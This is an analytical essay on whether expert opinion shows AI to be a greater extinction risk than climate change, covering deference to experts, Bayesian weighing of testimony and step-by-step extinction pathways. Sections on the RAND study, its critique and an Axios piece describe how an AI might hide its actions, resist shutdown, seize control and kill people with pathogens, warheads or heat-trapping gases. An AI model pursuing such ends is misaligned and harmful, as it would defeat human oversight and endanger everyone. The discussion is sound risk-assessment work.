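
"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, gives four reasons for concern. First, changes in climate played a part in the collapse of some past societies and in all five mass extinctions of roughly the past 500 million years. Second, warming could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. Third, food shortages, economic damage and other simultaneous strains could make connected systems fail together across the world. Fourth, a hotter climate could stop humanity from recovering from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. In most of these cases, heat alone doesn't kill everyone, and the outcome depends on how societies respond.

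Kemp and colleagues cited a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change as evidence that researchers neglect the worst cases. Only 189 of the papers, or 9 percent, had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Text analyses of IPCC reports had also found that the reports discuss warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify.

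Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic scenarios but denied that such scenarios are neglected. About half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts were of scenarios with very high emissions, which many researchers now consider implausible. Kemp and colleagues used a scenario for their own maps in which the world in 2100 relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues considered this scenario implausible too.

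They proposed a more realistic high scenario, which leads to 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Published projections of the economic damage from that much warming range from about 2 to 15 percent of global output. Even under the IPCC's most pessimistic economic assumptions, income per person more than doubles by 2100 in most countries. On these figures, the typical person in 2100 would be much richer than the typical person today, which is hard to reconcile with a civilisation near collapse.

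Burgess and colleagues also argued that apocalyptic predictions can do harm. Mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisations and to China's one-child policy. They suggested that catastrophic messages about climate may be damaging young people's mental health, citing an international survey in which 40 percent of young people were hesitant to have children. If predictions do cause such harm, that is a reason to speak carefully about extinction, but it doesn't change how probable extinction is.

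In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that such high emissions appear unlikely, but argued that temperatures could still reach the same levels if the Earth system responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. They also rejected the economic projections because the models behind them have well-known flaws. Natural scientists and economists often disagree about how much damage warming would do. Their main point was that Burgess and colleagues had confused catastrophe with high temperatures. A modest rise could cause a catastrophe if societies were fragile enough or reacted badly.

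The two sides were partly counting different things. A study of crop yields under very high emissions counts as research on an extreme scenario, but it may not cover famine, war or the collapse of states. Researchers could therefore use extreme scenarios too often and still neglect extreme outcomes. Burgess and colleagues have the stronger argument about emissions. Their reassurance about incomes is weaker, because a projection that assumes steady economic growth can't show whether a severe shock would end that growth.

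In their reply, Kemp and colleagues list five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human reaction. In their example, each layer independently has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance that all five do is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent, which leaves a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Readers could easily misuse this 5 percent figure. It matches the AI researchers' median only by coincidence, it rests on an invented 99 percent, and it refers to catastrophe, not extinction.

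The calculation also assumes that a failure in any single layer is enough to cause extinction. Extinction would probably require several failures at once, such as extreme warming, a worldwide collapse of food production and the failure of every surviving community to adapt. If all five layers had to fail, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of failing, the combined probability would be 1 in 100,000. But the layers are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues stress. A failure in one could make the others much more likely to fail, so the combined probability could be far higher. Nobody has measured how strongly the layers depend on one another.

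Neither side estimated the probability of extinction. They disagreed about how much attention the worst cases already receive and how plausible the routes to catastrophe are. The exchange shows that serious researchers consider the question open enough to study, but it is not evidence that any of them would put the probability near 5 percent.

### Three ways to read the silence

Climate scientists might say little about extinction because they think the risk is negligible, consider it a question for other fields, or don't know the answer.

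Schlosser's remarks are the best direct evidence that climate scientists think the risk of human extinction is negligible. Their general behaviour also supports this, since people who openly predict catastrophic impacts within their own lifetimes would probably speak up if they also expected extinction. But their silence is better evidence against high estimates of the risk than against low ones. Suppose that 90 percent of the scientists who saw a 10 percent chance of extinction would say so publicly, but only 10 percent of those who saw a 1 in 200 chance would. Silence from most of the field would then be strong evidence that few scientists hold the first view, but almost no evidence about how many hold the second.

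Existing research suggests that extinction falls largely outside climate science. Kelman's *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022) responded to "Climate Endgame" by pointing out that older work on disasters and industrial accidents had already dealt with rare, extreme risks. *Reply to Kelman* (2022), by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, agreed that there was a rich history to draw on but noted that few of these ideas had been applied to human extinction. Systematic scholarship on extinction began mainly in the 1990s, and one of its founding works was *The End of the World* by the philosopher John Leslie. The closest attempts to examine how climate change might cause extinction or global catastrophe have been popular science books. A climatologist can spend a whole career studying ice sheets or rainfall without having to consider whether anyone would survive a collapse of world trade.

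There is also good evidence that nobody knows the answer. Kemp and colleagues say climate damage involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that researchers don't know the probabilities of the outcomes or the exact chain of causes, and may not know the full range of possible outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe the same problem for extinction in general. They say researchers must "fumble in the dark with what we have", because some of the events that could cause extinction are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and several could interact in ways that are hard to model.

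The explanations are compatible, and each probably fits a different part of the question. A climate scientist might confidently dismiss the idea that heat alone could kill everyone, because that depends mostly on physical limits. The same scientist might leave the risk of a nuclear war over water or migration to other experts, who may not know its probability either. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a similar division in the wider literature. Ord and MacAskill consider direct extinction very improbable, while academics still debate whether warming could lead to extinction or collapse by any route.

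### Why a missing estimate is not zero

No group of climate scientists has supplied a nonzero probability of extinction from climate change. Entering zero in a table of extinction risks for that reason would settle the comparison with AI in advance, because any positive probability for AI, even one in a billion, would be higher.

Even a small doubt about what the silence means has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose an outsider is 90 percent sure that climate scientists are silent because the risk is practically zero, and gives the other 10 percent to the possibility that they don't know, in which case the risk could be around 1 percent. The outsider's overall estimate is then 10 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. An outsider who was 99 percent sure would arrive at 1 in 10,000. These match the figures that Ord and 80,000 Hours gave for climate change, although Ord's is for existential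 catastrophe and neither was calculated this way.

The argument from expert opinion requires only that climate scientists give extinction a lower probability than AI researchers do, not that they put it at zero. Only part of the AI researchers' 5 percent refers to extinction, and the size of that part is unknown. Schlosser's "very low, if not zero" almost certainly means less than 1 percent, even though the IPCC's "very unlikely" would allow up to 10 percent. A probability below 1 percent is low enough unless extinction makes up only a small share of the 5 percent. If it does, no published statement by a climate scientist is precise enough to show which risk is larger.

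## When an outsider should defer to an expert

The argument's last premise is that outsiders should adopt the views of the experts in each field. Philosophers who study testimony, or how people learn from what others tell them, disagree about this. Some think an outsider should simply adopt an expert's belief, while others think the outsider should treat it as evidence and weigh it against everything else they know.

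### What complete deference requires

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives complete deference an exact form. A person treats someone as an expert on a subject if, for every claim A within it,

P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x.

The left side is the probability the person gives to A, supposing that the expert's credence in A is x. Elga's example of an expert is a weather forecaster. Someone who defers completely to a forecaster, and learns that the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, also puts it at 60 percent. Elga adapted the term "expert" from Haim Gaifman's 1988 work and took the forecaster example from a 2003 paper by Alan Hájek. Bas van Fraassen had proposed a similar rule in 1984, the Reflection Principle, for deferring to one's own future opinions.

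Following the rule means trusting both the expert's judgement and the expert's information. A drunk forecaster's judgement is unreliable, so deferring to one would be a mistake. Someone who has secretly seeded the clouds would also be wrong to adopt a forecaster's 5 percent credence in rain, because the forecaster doesn't know about the seeding. The cloud seeder should instead adopt the credence the forecaster would have after learning about it. Elga writes this as P(A | the expert has credences P′) = P′(A | X), where X is the extra information.

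Anyone who reads the 2023 survey of AI researchers today is in a similar position to the cloud seeder, because the reader knows of three years of AI progress that the researchers could not take into account. To defer completely, the reader would have to adopt whatever estimate the researchers would give if they also knew of that progress, which might be much higher or much lower than 5 percent.

The rule is also hard to apply to a group whose members disagree, because nobody can match two different credences. Schwarz, in *When experts disagree on probabilities*, recommends averaging the experts' probabilities, weighted by how much one trusts each expert. Someone who trusted Yann LeCun (below 0.01 percent) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9 percent) equally would end up at about 50 percent. Schwarz points out that such a credence is not an opinion about the objective chance. A person can hold it while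 feeling sure that the true chance is either tiny or close to 100 percent.

Climate experts usually don't give a probability of extinction that an outsider could adopt. Adam Schlosser, for example, described the risk as "very low, if not zero", which rules out a high estimate for an outsider who defers to him but doesn't provide a specific number.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, a sensible listener would conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people can't be certain that they can recognise good advisers.

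### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) defends a strong form of deference, in which a person should treat an authority's belief as a reason that replaces their other reasons for or against a claim, rather than adding it to them. Zagzebski takes this idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, and doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry, though still aware of the hurry. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, describes a further condition, that the person would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it.

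The main argument for replacement is that it improves accuracy. If an expert is right more often than a layperson, a layperson who sometimes overrules the expert will be less accurate than the expert, because those decisions are only as reliable as the layperson's own judgement. Zagzebski compares this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. Humans choose green only 75 percent of the time, so they are right about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

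Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this view and argues that experts are advisers whose testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way, since they often hear one for each side and have to reach their own verdict.

Lackey gives several objections to the replacement view. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, a listener can recognise the claim as outrageous only by comparing it with other evidence, which the view forbids. The view also offers no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other. And people who ignore all other evidence for years have little else to base their beliefs on if they later lose faith in the authority.

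Lackey also answers the argument from accuracy. Someone could follow an expert every time because the expert's word always outweighs other evidence, without replacing that evidence. It would be even better to follow the expert except when the expert is clearly wrong. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, a paper on the same dispute, takes a middle position and argues that people should adopt neither approach as a general policy.

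Replacing one's own judgment with an expert's is most attractive when a layperson has good reason to think the expert is far more reliable, as with an astronomer who predicts eclipses. On Zagzebski's view, a person should defer only after conscientiously judging that doing so is more likely to lead to the truth. An outsider would therefore need grounds for thinking that AI researchers are reliable about extinction, not just skilled at building AI systems. So even on her view, the last premise doesn't hold automatically. Lackey's view suits the comparison better, because AI researchers contradict one another and climate scientists have mostly given no figure that could replace a layperson's own.

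### How much testimony should change an estimate

Treating testimony as evidence doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. The online essay *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* describes a standard answer, which is to treat another person's credence like any other evidence and respond to it using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores the difference between extinction and disempowerment. Suppose an outsider thinks the true risk from AI is either 10 percent or 0.1 percent, with equal probability. The expected risk, which is the probability-weighted average, is 5.05 percent. AI researchers then report a risk of 5 percent or more. The outsider thinks they would do so with probability 0.8 if the true risk were 10 percent. If it were 0.1 percent, the outsider thinks they would still do so with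 probability 0.4, perhaps because of the question's wording or because alarming ideas are common in their field.

The report is twice as likely if the risk is high, so the odds of a high risk go from 1:1 to 2:1. The outsider now gives the higher figure a probability of two thirds, and the expected risk rises to 6.7 percent.

For climate change, suppose the true risk is either 1 percent or 0.001 percent, again equally likely. The evidence is that climate scientists give no figure. Few people ask them for one and most study something else, so the probability that they would give none might be 0.7 if the risk were high and 0.9 if it were low.

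| Illustrative figures | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Possible true risks, equally likely | 10% or 0.1% | 1% or 0.001% |
| What the experts do | Report 5% or more | Give no figure |
| Probability of this if the risk is high | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Probability of this if the risk is low | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Expected risk before the testimony | 5.05% | 0.50% |
| Expected risk after the testimony | 6.7% | 0.44% |

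The climate scientists' silence lowers the expected risk only slightly, because they would probably have been silent whether the risk was high or low. Testimony is evidence about a risk only to the extent that its probability depends on how large the risk is. If AI researchers were equally likely to report a 5 percent risk whether the true risk was high or low, their report should not change an outsider's estimate, however eminent they were. If they had only a 0.08 probability of reporting 5 percent when the risk was low, the same report would raise the expected risk to 9.1 percent.

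In this example, the researchers' report raises the outsider's estimate above the researchers' own 5 percent. Weighing testimony therefore means working out which possibility the report supports, rather than moving part of the way towards someone else's number.

In this example, most of the gap between the two risks came from the outsider's starting assumptions. The outsider considered AI ten times as risky as climate change before hearing any testimony, and about fifteen times as risky afterwards. If the outsider had begun with the same two possibilities for both hazards, 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the estimates after the testimony would have been 6.7 percent for AI and 4.4 percent for climate change, making AI only about 1.5 times as risky.

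A direct answer from climate scientists could be far more informative than their silence. Suppose they studied the question and announced that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the probability of their announcing this would be 0.1 if the true risk were 1 percent and 0.9 if it were 0.001 percent. The announcement would then lower the outsider's expected risk from 0.50 to 0.10 percent.

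The extinction risk from climate change or AI could take any of a range of values, and nobody knows how likely experts would be to say what they do at each level of risk. But anyone who uses expert opinion to rank the two risks implicitly makes assumptions about those probabilities, and the ranking can't be more reliable than the assumptions.

### How an outsider can check an expert

To weigh testimony well, an outsider needs some idea of how reliable the experts are. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree:

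1. the arguments that each expert gives;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

AI researchers and climate scientists don't contradict each other, since each group is talking about its own hazard. An outsider comparing the two risks can therefore use Goldman's tests only to decide how far to trust each group separately. The tests apply more directly to disputes within a field, such as the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

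Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices can't use the tests to settle serious disputes, because applying them well takes expertise that novices lack. Many of Levy's examples come from disputes about climate change.

A novice usually can't check an expert's technical premises. But Goldman thinks that when two experts debate, a novice can sometimes notice that one rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and can take this as a sign that the first has more expertise. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will outperform a genuine expert who isn't skilled at debating, so polished rebuttals may show only debating skill.

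Respondents to the AI survey only entered a probability, so an outsider has no arguments to assess for its headline figure. Lackey thinks that experts who assert something should be able to answer questions about it. A doctor who passes on a colleague's diagnosis of cancer without having seen the test results may be right, but can't explain the diagnosis to the patient. Many respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines may be in a similar position. Other AI experts argue their case at length, but good arguments don't necessarily produce agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. An outsider is unlikely to do better than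 they did by judging who argued well.

In the climate dispute over "Climate Endgame", outsiders could see each side respond to the other's evidence. For example, Luke Kemp's team conceded that very high emissions appear unlikely, and a layperson can recognise a concession without understanding climate models. But neither side argued for a particular probability of extinction.

Goldman points out that a credential shows established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. A paper at a leading AI conference is good evidence of skill in machine learning, and being an IPCC author is good evidence of knowledge about climate. But training and exams in these fields don't cover how to estimate whether humanity would survive a disaster, so neither credential is evidence of that skill. Credentials may not settle disputes within a field either. Levy notes that Frederick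 Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent support to climate sceptics.

Goldman also separates a field's primary questions from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who can answer only the secondary questions is an expert in a weaker sense. This weaker expertise may be the most anyone can offer on human extinction. A scholar who knows all the proposed routes to extinction and the objections to each can give useful advice without knowing the true probability.

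When only one of two experts has a stake in the answer, an outsider has a good reason to prefer the other. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. AI researchers and climate scientists both have careers and funding at stake, so an outsider would need to know in which direction these interests bias each group's estimates, and how strongly.

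Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will be, but anyone can check on the day whether the astronomers were right. After enough correct predictions, a novice can trust astronomers without understanding their calculations.

Nobody can check predictions of human extinction this way. If humanity died out, no one would be left to check them, and if it survives the century, that will be consistent with a forecast of 0.01 percent, 5 percent or even 50 percent. An outsider can examine only the experts' records on other questions, such as how fast AI improves or the planet warms, and then has to judge how far success on those questions is evidence of skill at predicting extinction. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts in general are vulnerable to much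 the same cognitive biases as novices, and had argued in an earlier paper, from 2013, that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices.

Levy concludes that the tests mostly help people extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will also trust the credentials those institutions award. Elga thinks people should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely they think the adviser is to be right when the two of them disagree. This leads to a similar problem, because in practice people will defer most to advisers who share their views on related questions. A person who thinks machines could never have goals of their own will trust a researcher less for fearing such machines. Two careful outsiders could therefore give the same 5 percent estimate very different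 weights.

Levy's objection is strongest where the tests call for fine judgements, such as whether one group's incentives are worse than another's, and weaker where a test finds no evidence. A layperson can see that the survey gives no reasons for its median, that neither field tests its members on human survival, and that nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. These gaps rule out the kind of trust that people reasonably place in astronomers, though they do not show that the experts are wrong.

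### Why many agreeing voices can count as one

People most often decide whether to defer by checking whether experts agree, and experts agree little about extinction from AI. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a companion page to a book that warns of extinction from AI, treats this disagreement as a sign that the field is at an early stage, like alchemy. By contrast, it supposes that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have seen a substantial risk of global catastrophe from thermonuclear war. The comparison is plausible, but it weakens the case for deference, because researchers in an immature field may be right to worry but are less likely to know how large the risk is.

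Climate scientists largely agree that humans are warming the planet. Whether warming could kill everyone is a different question, and an outsider can't treat the consensus on the first as a consensus on the second.

Even near-unanimity can be poor evidence. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, a thousand followers add nothing. Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose two people, X and Y, both believe a claim H. The strength of their joint testimony is the product of two ratios:

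When two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H, an outsider can update on their agreement by multiplying the prior odds of H by this product: [P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does and H is false)]. The second ratio is conditional on X's belief because the two experts' beliefs may not be independent.

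The first ratio measures how strongly X's belief supports H, and the second measures how much Y's belief adds. If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The ratio is still 1 if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds support only if Y had some chance of noticing a mistake that X missed.

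Agreement among many researchers is much stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that the risk is high, and each researcher is twice as likely to be alarmed if the risk is high as if it is low. If ten researchers become alarmed independently, the odds of a high risk rise to 1,024 to 1, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 2 to 1.

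Chatbots are an unusually clear example of sources that agree without being independent. In November 2026, Kauk reported asking 241 large language models from 33 developers the AI survey's general question about extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The standard deviation of the surveyed researchers' answers was five times as large.

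Agreement among the 241 models is less impressive than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learn from largely overlapping collections of human writing, including published surveys of AI researchers. In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are "not independent judgments" and warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. An outsider who counted the models' answers in addition to the researchers' would partly be counting the same opinions twice.

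The models' median is twice the survey's, so they aren't simply repeating it. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0 percent for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2 percent at the expensive end. Kauk considers whether better models draw partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but says the results don't show this. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older ones', which could equally mean that newer models share more training data.

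Human researchers are clearly more independent than this. Their answers ranged so widely that they can't all have copied one source. Still, many of them may have read the same books and news stories about AI risk, which could push most of their answers in the same direction. Surveying more researchers measures their median view more precisely, but it doesn't remove an error they share. As Levy points out, some dependence is normal and healthy in science, where everyone relies on results they can't check, and it takes inside knowledge of a field to tell when there is too much.

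The same caution applies to reassurance about climate change. If ten climatologists each say that extinction is very unlikely because the IPCC doesn't list it among the risks, an outsider has heard one reason ten times. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it separately, for example by studying different things, such as the limits of human survival in extreme heat, the world's food supply and the risk of war.

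## Which experts know about each step towards extinction

The argument's third premise is that each field is an authority on whether its own hazard could kill everyone. An extinction pathway is the chain of events that leads from a hazard to the death of every human. No discipline studies the whole chain for either climate change or AI, so whether the premise is true depends on how much of each chain the field's experts know about.

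### The steps and the people who study them

| Hazard | Step | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Emissions | Energy analysts, economists, political scientists |
| Climate change | Warming | Climate scientists |
| Climate change | Failures of food supply and political order | Agronomists, economists, political scientists |
| Climate change | Collapse of societies worldwide | Historians, archaeologists, disaster researchers |
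| Climate change | Death of the last survivors | Demographers, epidemiologists, physiologists |
| AI | Dangerous capability | AI researchers |
| AI | Loss of control, or misuse | AI safety researchers, security analysts |
| AI | A means of mass killing | Biologists, weapons specialists |
| AI | Reach to everyone | Epidemiologists, demographers |

Climate scientists know best how much the planet will warm for a given amount of emissions. They have no special knowledge of how much coal people will burn, or of whether a few thousand survivors on a cool coast could sustain a population. The IPCC's authors include specialists in crops, health and economics, so climate research in the broad sense covers more of the steps towards extinction than atmospheric physics does. But these specialists mostly study damage to societies that still function.

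AI researchers know most about what AI can do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could end humanity, such as planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. AI researchers can test for all of these. Experts generally worry that people could then turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The risk of misuse depends partly on how many people would want to kill everyone, which a counter-terrorism analyst can judge better than a programmer.

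AI risk researchers have written much less about the last steps towards extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of about ninety pages, gives only one footnote to the possibility that humanity never recovers from a collapse. The footnote cites a single analysis from 2020 and describes the probability as extremely low.

Some AI researchers don't claim to be experts on every step towards extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. But according to Axios, he told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

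### Multiplying the steps together

The probability of extinction along one pathway is the product of the probabilities of its steps, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps A, B and C,

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance that someone builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, a 30 percent chance that people then misuse it or lose control of it, and a 30 percent chance that everyone then dies. The last figure covers both whether there is a means of killing people and whether it reaches everyone. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8 percent.

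Suppose that biologists and demographers, who know more than AI researchers about killing and survival, convince an outsider that the last figure should be 1 percent. The product falls to 0.06 percent, thirty times lower, even though the AI researchers may have been right about everything in their own field.

For climate change, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of extreme warming, a 5 percent chance that this warming damages food supplies and political order so badly that societies collapse worldwide, and a 0.1 percent chance that nobody survives the collapse. Multiplying these gives a 0.0005 percent chance of extinction, or 1 in 200,000. Climate physics helps estimate only the first of these figures, which also depends on future emissions.

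| Illustrative figures | The hazard arises | Control or order fails | Everyone dies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.8% |
| AI, lower last figure | 20% | 30% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Climate change | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| Climate change, higher last figure | 10% | 5% | 30% | 0.15% |

If better climate models halved the probability of extreme warming, the product for climate change would also halve, whereas disagreement about the last figure could easily change the product a hundredfold. In the table, AI is 3,600 times as likely as climate change to cause extinction if both hazards keep their original last figures. If AI has the lower last figure and climate change the higher one, climate change ranks first. There are good reasons to reject that combination, since a hostile AI, unlike a hotter climate, could hunt down survivors. But experts can't get the last figures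 from machine learning or atmospheric physics.

The first two figures for AI multiply to 6 percent, close to the AI survey's median of 5 percent. The survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher could give the median answer without having any opinion about whether AI could kill everyone.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead in two ways. First, each product covers only one pathway, and a hazard's total risk is at least as high as the risk from its most likely pathway, so someone who overlooks a pathway will underestimate the total. Second, a probability that is right in ordinary circumstances may be wrong once the earlier steps have happened. An epidemiologist might know how far a disease would spread with working hospitals and closed borders, but not if an AI system controlled both.

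### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the last steps of the AI pathway in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it.

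The team didn't ask whether AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They considered three means:

- **Nuclear war.** The team concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
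- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.
- **Changing the climate.** If AI only accelerated ordinary global warming, people could survive by moving, if necessary to the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, however, and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable.

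Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. An AI system would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and be able to keep going without people to maintain it.

AI researchers can say a lot about goals and deception, but the team's findings about the three means rested on estimates of ash, farmland, disease and heat-trapping gases, almost none of which required knowledge of AI. The team also applied the same standard to warming and to AI, and judged that ordinary warming would leave some people alive, while engineered pathogens or much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

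In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, disputed RAND's conclusion. It saw no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three means people had already thought of. It also argued that the RAND team had overlooked control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI system might likewise take control by killing very few people, and could then kill the rest by any means and over any length of time.

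This objection applies directly to the multiplication, because anyone estimating the last figure has to assume that control has already failed, and killing everyone might be much easier then than in today's world. The objection is less damaging to RAND than it sounds, because the team's four requirements already included control of key physical systems. A reader who commented on the reply also pointed out that losing control of AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any more able to wipe out humanity. The Dutch surrender shows that conquest can be easy, but the conquerors did not then try to kill the whole population. To judge how much easier an AI's control would make extermination, someone would need to know about AI, military occupation, genocide, and the biology of whatever weapon the AI used.

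### What AI researchers know about losing control of AI

Many AI researchers have never studied the loss-of-control step either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds of those were academics, and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. The respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

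| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to check and control AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
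| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

In Field's survey, 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. In the abstract, Field wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it, which exaggerates how unfamiliar the idea was. Even so, most respondents knew little about this central idea in the case for worrying about AI.

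People can understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Most AI researchers specialise in something other than safety, and unfamiliar terms are common within machine learning too. For example, 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool.

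Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Fifteen percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, the typical AI researcher may underestimate the chance of losing control of AI.

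The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlations were modest, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about AI safety. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them about the dangers of advanced technology. The readings hardly changed anyone's opinion, though reading a single passage is far from knowing the literature.

None of the four safety concepts concerns pathogens, food or the survival of small populations. An outsider who deferred to AI safety researchers instead of AI researchers in general would get better-informed judgements about control, but not necessarily about whether anyone would survive losing control.

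### Where economists and natural scientists disagree

The middle steps of the climate pathway cross from natural science into social science. The economist William Nordhaus surveyed nineteen experts from both fields about how much global warming would damage the world economy, and found that their answers differed enormously between disciplines (*Expert opinion on climate change*, 1994).

Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, published the individual answers of the eighteen who gave figures. These are the averages of each group's median estimates:

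| Loss of world output | 3°C of warming by 2090 | 6°C of warming by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

For 3°C of warming, the natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage as the mainly economist group. In an article that Willer (2023) submitted to Oregon's legislature, the economist Steve Keen quotes Nordhaus as saying that the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than the mainstream economists'. Keen gives averages of 12.3 and 0.4 percent. This gap is larger than the ninefold one, apparently because Nordhaus grouped the respondents differently.

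The size of the gap is unreliable because very few natural scientists took part. Their averages in the published data exactly match those of two respondents, who expected losses of 21 and 5 percent from 3°C of warming. One of these two, who was trained in natural science rather than in how economies respond to disasters, gave a 10 percent chance that 6°C of warming would wipe out all of the world's output. Taken literally, that would mean a substantial chance of something close to extinction at 6°C.

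Economists and natural scientists were each estimating something partly outside their own field. One respondent joked that economists know little about ecosystems and natural scientists know equally little about how well societies adapt. Another, apparently an atmospheric scientist, refused to give figures, writing "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates" from a single global temperature.

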